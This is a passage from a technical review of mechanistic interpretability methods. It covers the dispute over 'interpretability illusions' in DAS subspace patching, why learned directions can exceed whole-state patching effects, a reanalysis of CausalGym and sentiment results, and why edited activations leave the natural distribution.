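The DAS direction in the residual stream gave very different results, and Makelov and colleagues argue that it closely matches the model's own computation. They compared it with a direction derived from the circuit, using three heads that copy names. For each head, they computed the difference between its attention scores for the two names, then took the gradient of that difference with respect to the state after layer 8. The average of these gradients over heads and sentences is the direction to which the heads' choice of name is most sensitive. This direction is hand-specified because nobody trained it on the edited model's answers.

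The DAS direction and the gradient direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Both strongly separated sentences by the order of the names. The gradient direction, which was derived from the circuit and not fitted to the answer, reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, enough to reverse the average preference. The DAS direction reduced it by 140.7%. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the DAS direction had a larger effect because it could also influence other heads that help copy the name.

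Testing for a disconnected part was harder here because every direction in the residual stream could be read by at least one later head. They therefore considered only what the three name-copying heads could read. The query matrices of these heads read a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional state. The DAS direction had 91% of its length in that subspace, whereas a random direction would have about half. Removing the part outside the subspace lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

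They also traced the signal to its source and found that, among all the heads and MLPs, only the heads already known to write the position signal wrote different amounts along this direction for the two name orders. The layer-8 MLP did not, even though patching its illusory direction makes it write along this direction. They then examined how the direction behaved on ordinary web text, outside the template sentences.

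This is much better evidence than a large effect alone, because the direction has a known source, known components read it, and its effect remains when the part they don't read is removed. But several of the checks depend on the earlier circuit being right. For most behaviours, no one has identified such a circuit, so a researcher would have to do that analysis before repeating these checks.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream partly because everything that earlier layers compute at the last token has to pass through it. In contrast, the real signal can bypass an MLP through the residual stream while DAS opens a second route inside the MLP.

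### Why such directions should be common

Suppose two components communicate through a direction in the residual stream, and an MLP between them plays no part in this. Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP will probably still contain an illusory direction, because the two directions that combine to form one are both easy to find there.

The dormant ingredient exists because the MLP's output matrix can write any direction in the residual stream. Some activation pattern inside the MLP would therefore produce the direction that the two components use, even if no natural input ever produces that pattern. The disconnected ingredient exists because the residual stream already contains the signal when the MLP receives it as input. In GPT-2 Small, the nonlinear step preserved enough of the geometry of the states for the signal to remain detectable inside the null space.

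By this argument, it should hardly matter what the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues tested this by feeding the state to an MLP with random weights and training a DAS direction on its activations. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one from the trained MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the success must come from the MLP's position between the two groups of heads.

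They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a DAS direction in an MLP could often make the model give the answer to a different fact, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part. They connect this to the finding that editing a fact in the weights can work at layers that do not appear to store it.

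### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the test and its interpretation. They begin with the toy network and apply the null-space test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that is supposed to be obviously correct. It splits into

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

The first part is in the null space of the output weights, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If we keep only the second part, $r = (0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the edit adds

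$$r\,r^\top\Delta = 0.8 \times (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16),$$

which raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so by this test it would count as an illusion.

But the 20% depends on leaving $r$ at its original length of 0.45, and the interchange formula requires a direction of length one. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as an interchange along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which requires rescaling $r$ to length one. The edited state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so (0, 0, 1) keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but this arithmetic shows the opposite.

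With or without rescaling, though, the test does not identify (0, 0, 1) as the correct direction in the toy example. The part outside the null space of the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also points along (0, 2, 1), so this direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the correct direction keeps.

The test is more useful in GPT-2 than in the toy network. The toy network has only one output, so the space outside the null space is a single direction, and natural inputs vary along it. In GPT-2's MLP, that space has 768 dimensions, and the relevant part of the DAS direction varies little with the order of the names. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% therefore reflects a real difference between this direction and the one in the residual stream.

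Wu and colleagues conclude more generally from the toy network that a faithful direction will usually have some part in the null space. Earlier layers determine how states vary and later layers determine what gets read, so there is no reason for the natural states to lie perpendicular to the null space. In the toy network they all lie along (1, 0, 1), which is not perpendicular to it. A difference of means is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and interchanging along it reproduces the source state (5, 0, 5) exactly, even though the first number is disconnected.

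This is a good argument against rejecting a direction just because it has a null-space part. It is a weaker argument against the GPT-2 result, which is based on how much of the effect disappears when that part is removed.

### Was there anything to explain?

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP experiment found anything. They judge an explanation by its IIA, and the MLP direction had an IIA of 4.2% in a model that solves the task about 92% of the time. They had found an IIA of about 85% for Alpaca, and by comparison they interpret 4.2% as a failed search. On this view, there was no illusion because nobody would have mistaken the MLP direction for the model's position variable.

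They reran the experiment and got nearly the same figures, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The output of the layer-8 attention block reached about 48%, while the MLP's output stayed at 0% in every layer. Both groups therefore agree that the layer-8 MLP does not normally carry the position signal, but they disagree about whether DAS found a misleading direction there or failed to find a good one.

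Wu and colleagues point out that a percentage decrease in the logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes in a model's output. If the probability of one of two names falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although that name is still the more likely one.

But GPT-2 started from a much stronger preference. An average logit difference of 3.3 means odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that the position signal normally comes from four heads, so one component should not be able to reverse the answer. Three components with this effect could reverse it together. The effect is real, but checking IIA would have kept a researcher from overinterpreting it, at least in this experiment.

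The experiment on facts doesn't have that problem, because the patches often did change the answer. Wu and colleagues instead object that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so the result supports nothing more interesting than an algorithm that returns the source's answer. This criticism seems right, because DAS can choose the edited state so freely when it has only one pair to fit. The experiment shows how a badly constrained search can succeed, but it provides little evidence about DAS directions that work on many new examples.

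Wu and colleagues also object to using the spread of states along the two parts of the direction as evidence. They argue that such correlations can't support causal claims, since a quantity can track a concept without affecting the answer. That is true, but whether a direction is dormant depends partly on how much it varies, which has to be measured on natural inputs. The causal part of the argument rests on the patching results.

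### One computation with two descriptions

The most basic disagreement is about what the toy network does. In its original coordinates, the network copies $x$ into the third number and reads it from there. But we can replace the first two coordinates with the diagonals (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The first diagonal then contributes $x$ to the output, the second contributes $-x$, and the third number contributes $x$:

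$$y = x - x + x.$$

Patching 5 into the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Patching it into the last gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. On this view, (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries one of two copies of the input, and the second term normally cancels its effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that both directions are valid ways to match the algorithm to the network. They say a well-supported case in a real model would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

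Makelov and colleagues had already conceded the point for the toy network. Their appendix rotates its hidden state so that the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and they call the distinction in the original coordinates artificial. They argue that a real transformer is different because it has distinct components. To make the MLP direction look like the normal route in GPT-2, the rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream or attention head outputs. These components seem to do different kinds of work. Attention heads handle much of the copying and comparing of words in a prompt, while studies have linked MLPs to recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixes them would be more complicated and harder to connect with other findings.

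We can also describe this cancellation within the MLP alone. The MLP's output is the sum of a contribution along the DAS direction and a contribution from everything else. When the order of the names changes, both contributions change, and the changes nearly cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this could be a real mechanism, and note that some attention heads counteract others. But they doubt that strong features which cancel almost exactly are common. Their argument predicts such a pair in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs really took part in the task. The random MLP strengthens this point, because we can describe its activations with the same kind of cancellation.

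The conference version of the study, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, appeared later in 2024 with an additional author, Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop DAS and co-written the reply. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) still use the word "illusion" and write that a patch can "fabricate" a variable. They also say the effect appears strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset, which fits the criticism of the fact experiment. They do not discuss the reply in the main text, so the paper does not settle whether the cancelling description is legitimate.

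### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about things that can be measured, such as the size of the effect, the role of the null space and the position of the signal after layer 8. The two groups got similar IIA figures, and they agree about where the signal is and that directions of this kind should be common. They disagree about how much can be concluded from the MLP result. Experiments can also test how well such a direction works on new examples, which was the weak point of the fact experiment.

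Whether the MLP contains no position signal or two signals that cancel is harder to treat as a factual question. In an unedited run, $x$ and $x - x + x$ are the same number, so no observation of normal behaviour can distinguish them. The choice between the two descriptions depends on what an explanation is for. Both may qualify if it only has to predict the results of a specified set of interventions. But understanding, as defined at the start, requires identifying the components that make the model's answer depend on the order of the names in normal use. The MLP direction fails this test because replacing the whole MLP vector does not transfer that dependence. An intervention can make GPT-2's layer-8 MLP write the position signal, but this doesn't explain how GPT-2 chooses a name.

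*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by patching only in the residual stream and choosing subspaces that share as little information as possible. In the toy network, the two diagonals always have components of equal size, so knowing one reveals the other, and changing only one creates a combination that no input produces. The criterion would therefore reject either diagonal alone, but it would also reject (0, 0, 1), because the first and third numbers are always equal. It would choose (1, 0, 1)/√2, the only direction along which the natural states vary. This avoids unnatural combinations without having to decide which of the two copies the model uses.

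Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of a direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. In GPT-2's MLP, the direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole vector has −8%, which is a clear warning. But the toy network's illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, and the validated direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). The size of an effect can't identify an illusion in the original sense, because such an illusion depends on how the effect arises. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that whole-state patching shows how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site, but does not distinguish an illusion from latent structure.

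They suggest searching for inputs that activate such a pathway without any edit, which could narrow the dispute. If some natural text makes the layer-8 MLP write a strong position signal, the pathway is part of what GPT-2 can do by itself, even though GPT-2 never uses it on the template sentences. If a thorough search finds no such text, there is a stronger case that the pathway is a product of the intervention.

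## Why can part of a state change the answer more than the whole state?

In GPT-2 Small, copying only the component along the DAS direction that Makelov and colleagues validated reduced the logit difference more than copying the entire state at the same site. This is odd because the entire state includes any information about the order of the names that the direction carries.

The gap is much larger on the *CausalGym* benchmark (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024). In Pythia-1b, DAS directions scored 10.7 on average and whole-state patching scored 4.2. Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b moved the logit difference 109.8% of the way from one review's value to the other's. Copying the whole state at the same site moves it exactly 100%.

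A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without isolating the variable any better, and training with a loss that rewards larger effects will select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of the excess, the part of the effect beyond whole-state patching, comes from this selection rather than from DAS separating the variable from other information in the state that works against it.

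### The effects of the parts add up

As before, $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ is the source state minus the base state at a site, $z$ is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, and $T$ is the total effect on $z$. Let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the state, so a small change $u$ in the state changes $z$ by about $w^\top u$. The derivation is first-order, so it treats $z$ as a linear function of the state between the two runs.

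An interchange along a direction $d$ of length one adds $d\,d^\top\Delta$ to the base state. Its effect is therefore

$$e(d) \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to a change along $d$, and the second how far the two runs differ along $d$. Copying the whole state adds $\Delta$ and has the effect $w^\top\Delta$. Now take a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$. The components of $\Delta$ along them add up to $\Delta$, so

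$$e(d_1) + e(d_2) + \dots + e(d_n) \approx w^\top\Delta.$$

Patching one of these directions can change the answer more than patching the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number. Patching the whole state includes their combined negative effect, while patching the single direction leaves it out.

That doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a second mechanism which opposes the first, as a two-number example from Tanyel and Ayvaz shows. Let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the input changes only the first number, while the output responds equally to both. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does an interchange along (1, 0), the direction in which the input moves the state.

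The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, 22.5 degrees from each. It is approximately (0.92, 0.38), and an interchange along it adds (0.854, 0.354) to the state. The effect is 0.854 + 0.354, or about 1.207. An interchange along the perpendicular direction adds the rest of $\Delta$, (0.146, −0.354), and has an effect of −0.207.

The negative effect arises only because we split a horizontal change into two slanted ones, not because of an opposing mechanism. The best direction raises the second number by 0.354, although the input never changes that number, and the perpendicular direction lowers it by the same amount. In this example, (1, 0) isolates the variable perfectly, and the direction with the larger effect describes what the input does less accurately.

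If the gradient is instead $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the first number. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ still has an effect of 0.5. This direction combines a disconnected and a dormant direction, as in the dispute in the previous section, and the same formula covers it.

Researchers usually fit one direction to many pairs of inputs. The average effect is then $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the average over pairs of the symmetrised product of $w$ and $\Delta$:

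$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\right)\right].$$

The sum of this matrix's eigenvalues is the effect of whole-state patching. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the largest effect that any single direction can have, and the corresponding eigenvector is the direction that has it. A loss that always improves with a larger effect selects this eigenvector. For a single pair,

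$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^\top\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right),$$

which exceeds $w^\top\Delta$ unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

The formula is exact for the network with three hidden numbers from the previous section, because that network is linear. Whole-state patching and the disputed direction both raised its output from 1 to 5. With $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$, the largest possible effect is about 8.3, so a direction trained to raise the output as far as possible would bring it to about 9.3, although the network only copies its input.

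### How far the best direction can exceed the whole

At the final state, just before the model computes its logits, the gradient has almost the same direction for every pair if the task has only two possible answers. It is roughly the difference between the two answers' columns in the unembedding matrix. Let $\theta$ be the angle between this direction and the average change in the state. For a direction at an angle $\varphi$ from the average change towards the gradient, the effect relative to the whole is

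$$\frac{\cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta-\varphi)}{\cos\theta}.$$

This equals 1 at $\varphi = 0$ and again at $\varphi = \theta$. So the average change and the gradient each have the same effect as the whole state, while every direction between them has a larger one. The maximum lies halfway, at $\varphi = \theta/2$, where the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.207, as in the example. It rises to 1.5 at 60 degrees, 3.4 at 80 and 6.2 at 85. The ratio grows because the effect of the whole state shrinks towards zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees, while the effect of the best direction stays at or above half of $\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|$.

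Tanyel and Ayvaz found that large angles are normal, with a median of 79.7 degrees across the two-answer tasks in 13 models. At that angle, most of the change in the final state is irrelevant to the choice between the two answers. A loss that rewards larger effects can therefore favor a part of the state that leaves out much of this irrelevant change, with up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

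The result also depends on all pairs sharing one readout direction. If the state change and the readout both lie along $(1, 0)$ for one pair and along $(0, 1)$ for another, then any single direction has at most half the average effect of the whole state. Something like this happens in the name task when the sentences draw on twenty different names. The median effect of DAS with one direction was only 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect in each model. With 16 directions, it exceeded the total effect in every model.

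### Changing only the loss

The final state is a good place to test the theory because copying it from the source run always changes $z$ by exactly $T$, so the reference is exact.

Tanyel and Ayvaz used 14 models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, facts and names. For each model and task, they trained DAS directions with different losses, using the same three random starting points for each loss. They kept 1,168 combinations of model and task that had enough test pairs and a clearly positive total effect.

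With cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, the trained direction's effect exceeded the total effect $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. With a squared-error loss that penalised any distance from each pair's $T$, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. The model, data and starting directions were the same, so the loss must account for the difference.

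The angle, measured on the training pairs before any training, also predicted the largest effect a single direction could have, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. For the movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula predicts a maximum of 3.14 times $T$, and DAS reached 2.98 times $T$. These checks exclude Gemma-2-9B, for which the linear approximation was less accurate, mostly because the model compresses large logits before its softmax.

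The loss is again the reason in most of the cases where the best direction could exceed $T$ but cross-entropy did not find one that did. Nearly all of these cases come from sentences in which the base answer is always "ever", a word that needs a negation such as "no" earlier in the sentence. The models gave "ever" a median probability of under 1%. Making it even less likely raises the log odds a lot but barely improves the cross-entropy, which depends on the probability of the source's answer, so the loss did little to push DAS toward that part of the possible effect.

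The change of noun between base and source does not explain why DAS directions exceed $T$. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the two often have different nouns as well as different numbers, such as "minister" and "senators". If the change of noun shifted the answer the wrong way, swapping the whole state would include that shift, and a good direction would avoid it. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and the DAS directions still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. Something else that always accompanies the plural could still be a confound.

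Overfitting in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the excess either. On sentence templates that DAS had not been trained on, its directions exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases of the task with two names. Testing on new examples can rule out an effect that depends on particular training examples, but not a push that works on every sentence of the same kind. Effects were smaller when the test sentences differed more from the training sentences. Directions trained on one set of grammatical constructions had a median effect of 0.45 times $T$ on others, and sentiment directions trained on movie reviews had an effect of 0.83 times $T$ on other templates.

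### Inside the network

At most earlier sites, as with a single word of the movie review, copying the whole state has a smaller effect than $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured this effect separately at each site. They covered 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. In each model, they used every second layer and the last token of each region of the sentence, such as its subject or verb.

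The change in the input reached 18,221 of these sites. At 16,489 of them, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect on the log odds than copying the whole state did, with a median excess of $0.14T$. At 8,800 of those, the DAS patch also made the model prefer the source's answer on significantly more pairs than copying the whole state did.

Whole-state patching at a single site can understate what the model does there. When two words carry the same information, replacing one may change little if the other remains. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other site in the same layer, and measured how much the first site added. They used whichever setting gave the larger effect on the training pairs. DAS still had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 15,998 sites.

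At 4,300 sites, the whole state had no detectable positive effect even with this allowance, but DAS changed the answer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$ and nine in ten below 0.43 times $T$. They are still a problem when using DAS to locate a computation, because a map of its effects would mark thousands of sites that seem to contribute nothing on these inputs. Even if two features at such a site cancelled each other, later layers would receive only their net effect, which is close to zero.

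Much of the excess inside the network involves attention. If a head gives the verb a weight of 1% in the base run, it hardly uses the information stored at that position. The weights are a softmax of the head's scores, so the verb's score must rise by about 4.6 for its weight to reach 50%.

Whole-state patching changes this score by $a^\top\Delta$, where $a$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the state. If the head doesn't respond to $\Delta$, the difference between the two runs, this product is zero and the attention weight stays at about 1%. Patching only along a direction halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$ can still raise the score by up to $\tfrac12\|a\|\,\|\Delta\|$, for the same reason as in the example with $w = (0,1)$. The head then attends to a position it would normally almost ignore.

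To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch while holding all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched base run. This removed 58% of DAS's total excess effect over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the whole-state effect. In the movie reviews, for example, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of about $0.09T$. Patching only the DAS direction had an effect of $0.86T$, which fell to $0.09T$ with attention held fixed.

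The linear theory is less reliable here than at the final state. Its ranking of sites by the size of their excess had an average correlation of 0.62 with the measured ranking, and at 4,894 sites a DAS direction had a larger effect than the theory's predicted maximum. Holding attention fixed removed 85% of the effect at those sites, so the nonlinear step in attention probably explains much of the error. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects were measured by running the model.

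### Is training itself the problem?

A loss that targets the total effect $T$ works well at the final state but not inside the network. If the model produces only a tenth of $T$ through some site, training a direction to produce all of $T$ there still pushes its effect above that of patching the whole state. In the six small models, directions trained this way exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09 times $T$, nearly as much as the 0.11 for cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the effect of whole-state patching at the same site as the target for the squared error, the excess almost vanished.

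They also tried three directions that need no training. Each figure below is a direction's total effect across sites divided by the total for whole-state patching. The figures exclude the name task, where the kind of sentence doesn't determine the answer.

| Direction | Effect relative to the whole state |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.88 |
| Mean gradient of $z$ | 0.93 |
| Halfway between the two | 2.11 |

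The first two directions have slightly smaller effects than the whole state, and the direction between them has more than twice the whole state's effect, as we would expect from the angle formula. Nobody fitted any of the three directions to its effect, so the excess depends on which direction we patch, not on training itself. A hand-specified direction can therefore have a large excess if the method for constructing it happens to mix how the state changes with what the output responds to. The difference of means avoids this because it uses only the states.

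Matching the effect of the whole state does not identify the right direction either, because many directions can have that same effect. In the example with $w = (1, 1)$, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 both have an effect of exactly 1. The first is how the input changes the state, and the second is what the output responds to. A loss that targets an effect of 1 is equally low for both.

### What CausalGym ranks

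CausalGym contains 29 tasks about English grammar, most adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of tests. Each example is a pair of grammatical sentence beginnings that call for different next words. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". A method supplies one direction at each site. Arora and colleagues interchange along that direction and measure the effect $e$, the change in the log odds of the two words. They fit the directions on 400 examples and test them on 100 others.

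To compute a method's overall score, we take its largest average effect across regions of the sentence at each layer, then average these values over all layers. The reasoning is that information from the input has to be present somewhere in every layer to reach the output, so a good method should find an effective direction in every layer.

Arora and colleagues were already concerned that DAS might do well because it has access to the model's output during training. For each task they made a control version with arbitrary answers. In a task about pronouns, the direction had to make the model say "dog" where it should say "he", and "give" where it should say "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. These are the averages for Pythia-1b:

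| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Whole-state patching | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| *k*-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but the probe is more selective. (Selectivity can be higher than the effect because a patch may make the control answer less likely.) Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the output. They included whole-state patching in an appendix and described it there as more expressive than any of the other interventions. It replaces far more numbers, but nothing in it can be fitted to the output.

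Some individual results are hard to interpret as the model's own behaviour. One task uses sentences like "While the students dressed, the comedian who told bad jokes", where the comma makes "was" a likely next word and removing it favours "for". In Pythia-1b, whole-state patching scored 3.2 on this task, meaning it multiplied the odds by about 25. DAS scored 22.1, meaning it multiplied them by nearly four billion.

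Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every published score by the score of whole-state patching on the same task. At each of the nine model sizes, the median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other six methods together did so in 112 of 1,740.

They also found an error in the released code, which used the base sentence's token positions in the source run and the source sentence's positions in the base run. On 19 of the 29 tasks these positions sometimes differ, and the code then read the wrong token or even padding. This made the hand-specified methods look worse than they are. In models with up to 410 million parameters, fixing the error raised the difference-of-means score on these tasks from 0.58–0.78 times the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98 times. The probes also came close to the whole-state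 score.

With the correction, DAS still comes first on all 19 tasks, at a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the experiments in six models, almost the entire lead was excess, not a result of DAS finding better sites. Whole-state patching had about the same effect at the sites DAS preferred as at its own best sites.

So the ranking shows which method can move the output furthest, but this is a poor measure of how well a method locates a grammatical feature. On these tasks, a single difference-of-means direction has nearly the same effect as the whole state. That direction would rank above DAS if we ranked the methods by how closely they match the effect the model itself produces.

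Arora and colleagues' main conclusion about how the model works holds up much better. They studied sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any", while the same sentence beginning with "The" should continue with "some". From the DAS effects in Pythia-1b, they inferred that information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary "has", and finally to the main verb.

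Whole-state patching gives the same path. Its largest effect is at the first word up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at the auxiliary up to layer 8, and at the main verb from layer 9. However, the best site for DAS remains the first word through layer 8. From layer 6, DAS has an effect there of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$, while patching the whole state has an effect of at most 0.06 times $T$. Holding attention fixed removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. Someone who relied on DAS alone could reasonably conclude that the model still takes the negation from the first word in those layers, although the negation has mostly moved to later words.

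### The 109.8% sentiment direction

The sentiment result looks like a clear case of the same problem. Tigges and colleagues trained DAS to maximise the logit difference, an objective that rewards only the size of the effect. Difference of means scored 73.9%, their probe 71.1%, and DAS 109.8%. DAS subspaces with two and three dimensions scored 110.4% and 110.2%, so extra directions added almost nothing.

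The published number is weaker evidence than it seems that part of a state can change the answer more than the whole state. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the code behind it patches the direction at every token of a layer, which is why the whole state gives exactly 100%. But the code trains the direction only at the adjective, so the training never rewarded a larger effect across all those positions. The test also has only 22 to 28 prompts per model.

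They repeated the experiment in seven models with three starting points each. Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4% that accounts for the choice of the best layer. The other models ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%, and no interval lay entirely above 100%. Without a statistical correction for the small number of prompts, however, the interval for Pythia-410m, which scored highest, would start at 104.8%. The published 109.8% may therefore be noise around 100%, unlike the excesses on CausalGym, which appear in almost every task.

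### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should compare it with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, both alone and together with one other site in the same layer. Use the training pairs to choose the setting with the larger effect, and report its size on the test pairs with a confidence interval. At the final state, or when patching every position of a layer, this effect is exactly $T$.
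2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't take this as evidence that the model uses the site.

In each case, they also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the setting in step 1. It works for a direction from any source. Here is how it turns out for DAS on reviews like "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects as multiples of $T$:

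| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Adjective, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Verb, layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

In the whole-state column, the adjective in layer 8 seems a better place to find sentiment than the verb in layer 10, but the order is reversed when only part of the state is changed. No attention follows the final state, so holding attention fixed makes no difference there. Any amount by which the part's effect exceeds the whole's at that state comes entirely from the angle between the change in the state and the direction the output responds to.

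The check compares only sizes, so the disputed direction in the three-number network would pass it. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, since the reference may include what the site adds in combination with another site. The reference also covers at most two sites at a time, so it can miss information that the model spreads over three or more words.

The evidence is also limited in scope. All the models are base models, without the later training that makes them assistants, and the detailed results inside the network come from six small ones. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but on only three tasks. The rule that the effects of the parts add up is a first-order approximation for perpendicular directions, so it may not hold for sparse autoencoder features.

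Above all, these experiments test interchanges, and steering works differently. Adding a steering vector $\alpha v$ changes $z$ by about $\alpha\,w^\top v$, which doesn't depend on a source state or on the difference $\Delta$ between two runs. For a vector of fixed length, the effect is largest when $v$ points along the gradient rather than halfway towards it. A trained steering vector could still get its effect from directions in which inputs barely move the state, but the DAS figures don't measure how often that happens.

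## How often do optimized interventions get the right answer by the wrong mechanism?

Successful interventions that bypass an ordinary language model's own computation can't be counted directly, because nobody knows which ones they are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore hid extra pathways in four models and checking which successes depended on them was then possible. When the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on that pathway. In the same models without extra pathways, a test for such out-of-range activity flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods. The first figure describes what training does when a shortcut exists, while the second estimates how often real interventions use one, although the test misses some kinds of shortcut completely.

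### Why edited states leave the natural distribution

The natural distribution is the range of states a model computes on unedited inputs. If an intervention produced only complete sets of states from that range, the later layers would behave as they do on some real input, so the intervention could not work through a hidden pathway.

Grant and colleagues show with a simple case why interchanges can't guarantee this. Suppose that the states for one class of input fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two states on its edge, $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$. An interchange that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives

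$$\hat h = c + (r, r), \qquad \|\hat h - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt2\, r.$$

In the worst case, the mixture is 41% further from the centre than any natural state. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, about one random pair in ten gives a mixture outside it.

The problem also arises with shapes other than discs. A set of states contains all its mixtures only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box aligned with the coordinate axes meets this condition. DAS uses rotated axes, so the box would have to line up with the directions DAS has learned.

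Methods that don't train on the output have the same problem. Grant and colleagues shifted states in Llama 3 8B Instruct by a difference of means, replaced states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and repeated the Boundless DAS experiment on prices. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, edited states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

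Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions, adding a difference-of-means vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point will almost never land exactly on another one. But by this standard, even a shift of one part in a million counts as leaving the states that prompts can produce. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that some prompt could have the same effect as a steering vector, but it doesn't show whether the later layers treat the steered state unusually.

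### When divergence is harmless

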